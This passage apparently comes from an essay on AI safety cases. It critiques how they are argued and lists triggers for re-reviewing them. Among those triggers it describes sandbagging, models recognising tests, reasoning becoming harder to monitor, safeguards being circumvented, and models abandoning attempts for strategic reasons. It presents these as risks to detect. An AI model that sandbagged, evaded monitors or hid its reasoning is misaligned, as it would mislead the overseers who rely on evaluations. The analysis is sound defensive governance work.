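One of their more technical complaints is that, in a published AI safety case template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. This matters especially for mixed prerequisites, because a hidden tendency is easy to miss when the argument is not written out. If the developer had to explain why a failed test shows inability, it would have to state the premise that the model tried, and a reviewer could then challenge that premise.

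Feakins and colleagues also object to writing a separate safety case for each stage, such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. OpenAI's September guidelines, which came later, extend safety documentation back into training, as Feakins and colleagues would want, but still treat reinforcement learning separately from deployment.

The criticism is less fair to Balesni and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that their arguments should apply throughout a system's life because harm can happen before release. Feakins and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the tests in the AI literature are rigorous and could be an important part of safety evaluation.

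The comparison with aerospace also has limits. An engineer can specify how strong a turbine blade must be and choose a material that meets the specification, but a developer who aims for an honest model has to find out after training whether the model is honest. Testing the finished product will therefore probably always matter more for AI than for aircraft.

Still, the objection is right about the fallback sequence. A developer that waits until the inability argument fails may find that earlier decisions have ruled out the alternatives. For example, a developer that has chosen a design whose reasoning nobody can read cannot later rely on reading that reasoning. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers weigh this kind of risk before development starts. A developer should therefore decide early which argument it expects to need once the inability argument fails, and avoid design choices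 that would rule that argument out.

Greenblatt thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. People who have to argue that a product is safe may indeed stop looking for signs that it isn't. One way to counter this is to ask a separate team to write the opposing case, as the reviewers of Google DeepMind's argument did.

### When to review the case again

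A fixed review date is useful as a backstop but too slow on its own. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed to reassess at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. thezvi noted that OpenAI cancelled the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra less than a month after Astra's release. Several new models could therefore appear between two scheduled reviews.

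OpenAI also has to revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or if new integrations increase the risk. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, these processes apply to models released externally, and to internal use only in some cases that involve getting round oversight.

A safety case with a mixed prerequisite needs a longer list of triggers:

- A test result crosses a threshold or breaks the trend. An unexpected jump may mean that the margin has gone. Balesni and colleagues recommend investigating an unexpected fall or plateau in a larger model too, because it may be a sign of sandbagging.
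- The model recognises tests more often, or its reasoning becomes harder to monitor. Either change weakens evidence that the developer collected earlier.
- The model's tendencies change, as they did with the persistence of OpenAI's long-running model.
- The model gets new tools, memory, data or users. Even an unchanged model can then have new routes to harm.
- Somebody changes a safeguard or finds a way round it.
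- The model causes an incident or attempts to. thezvi wants developers to count an attempt even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up for strategic reasons, because a blocked attempt is still evidence about tendency.

A new safety case is not always necessary. Help Net Security reports that after OpenAI found that Astra might have critical cybersecurity abilities, the company extended its strict monitoring rules from training and evaluations to all use of Astra that involved tools. That was a reasonable first step because it strengthened the safeguards before anyone had settled how capable the model was.

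Altman and Brockman have proposed requiring all companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate each time their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. InfoCom reports that the two would set these limits using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, and other evaluations. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models.

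OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and does not capture improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. If perplexity were the only trigger, a model could become much better at planning or stealth without setting off a review.
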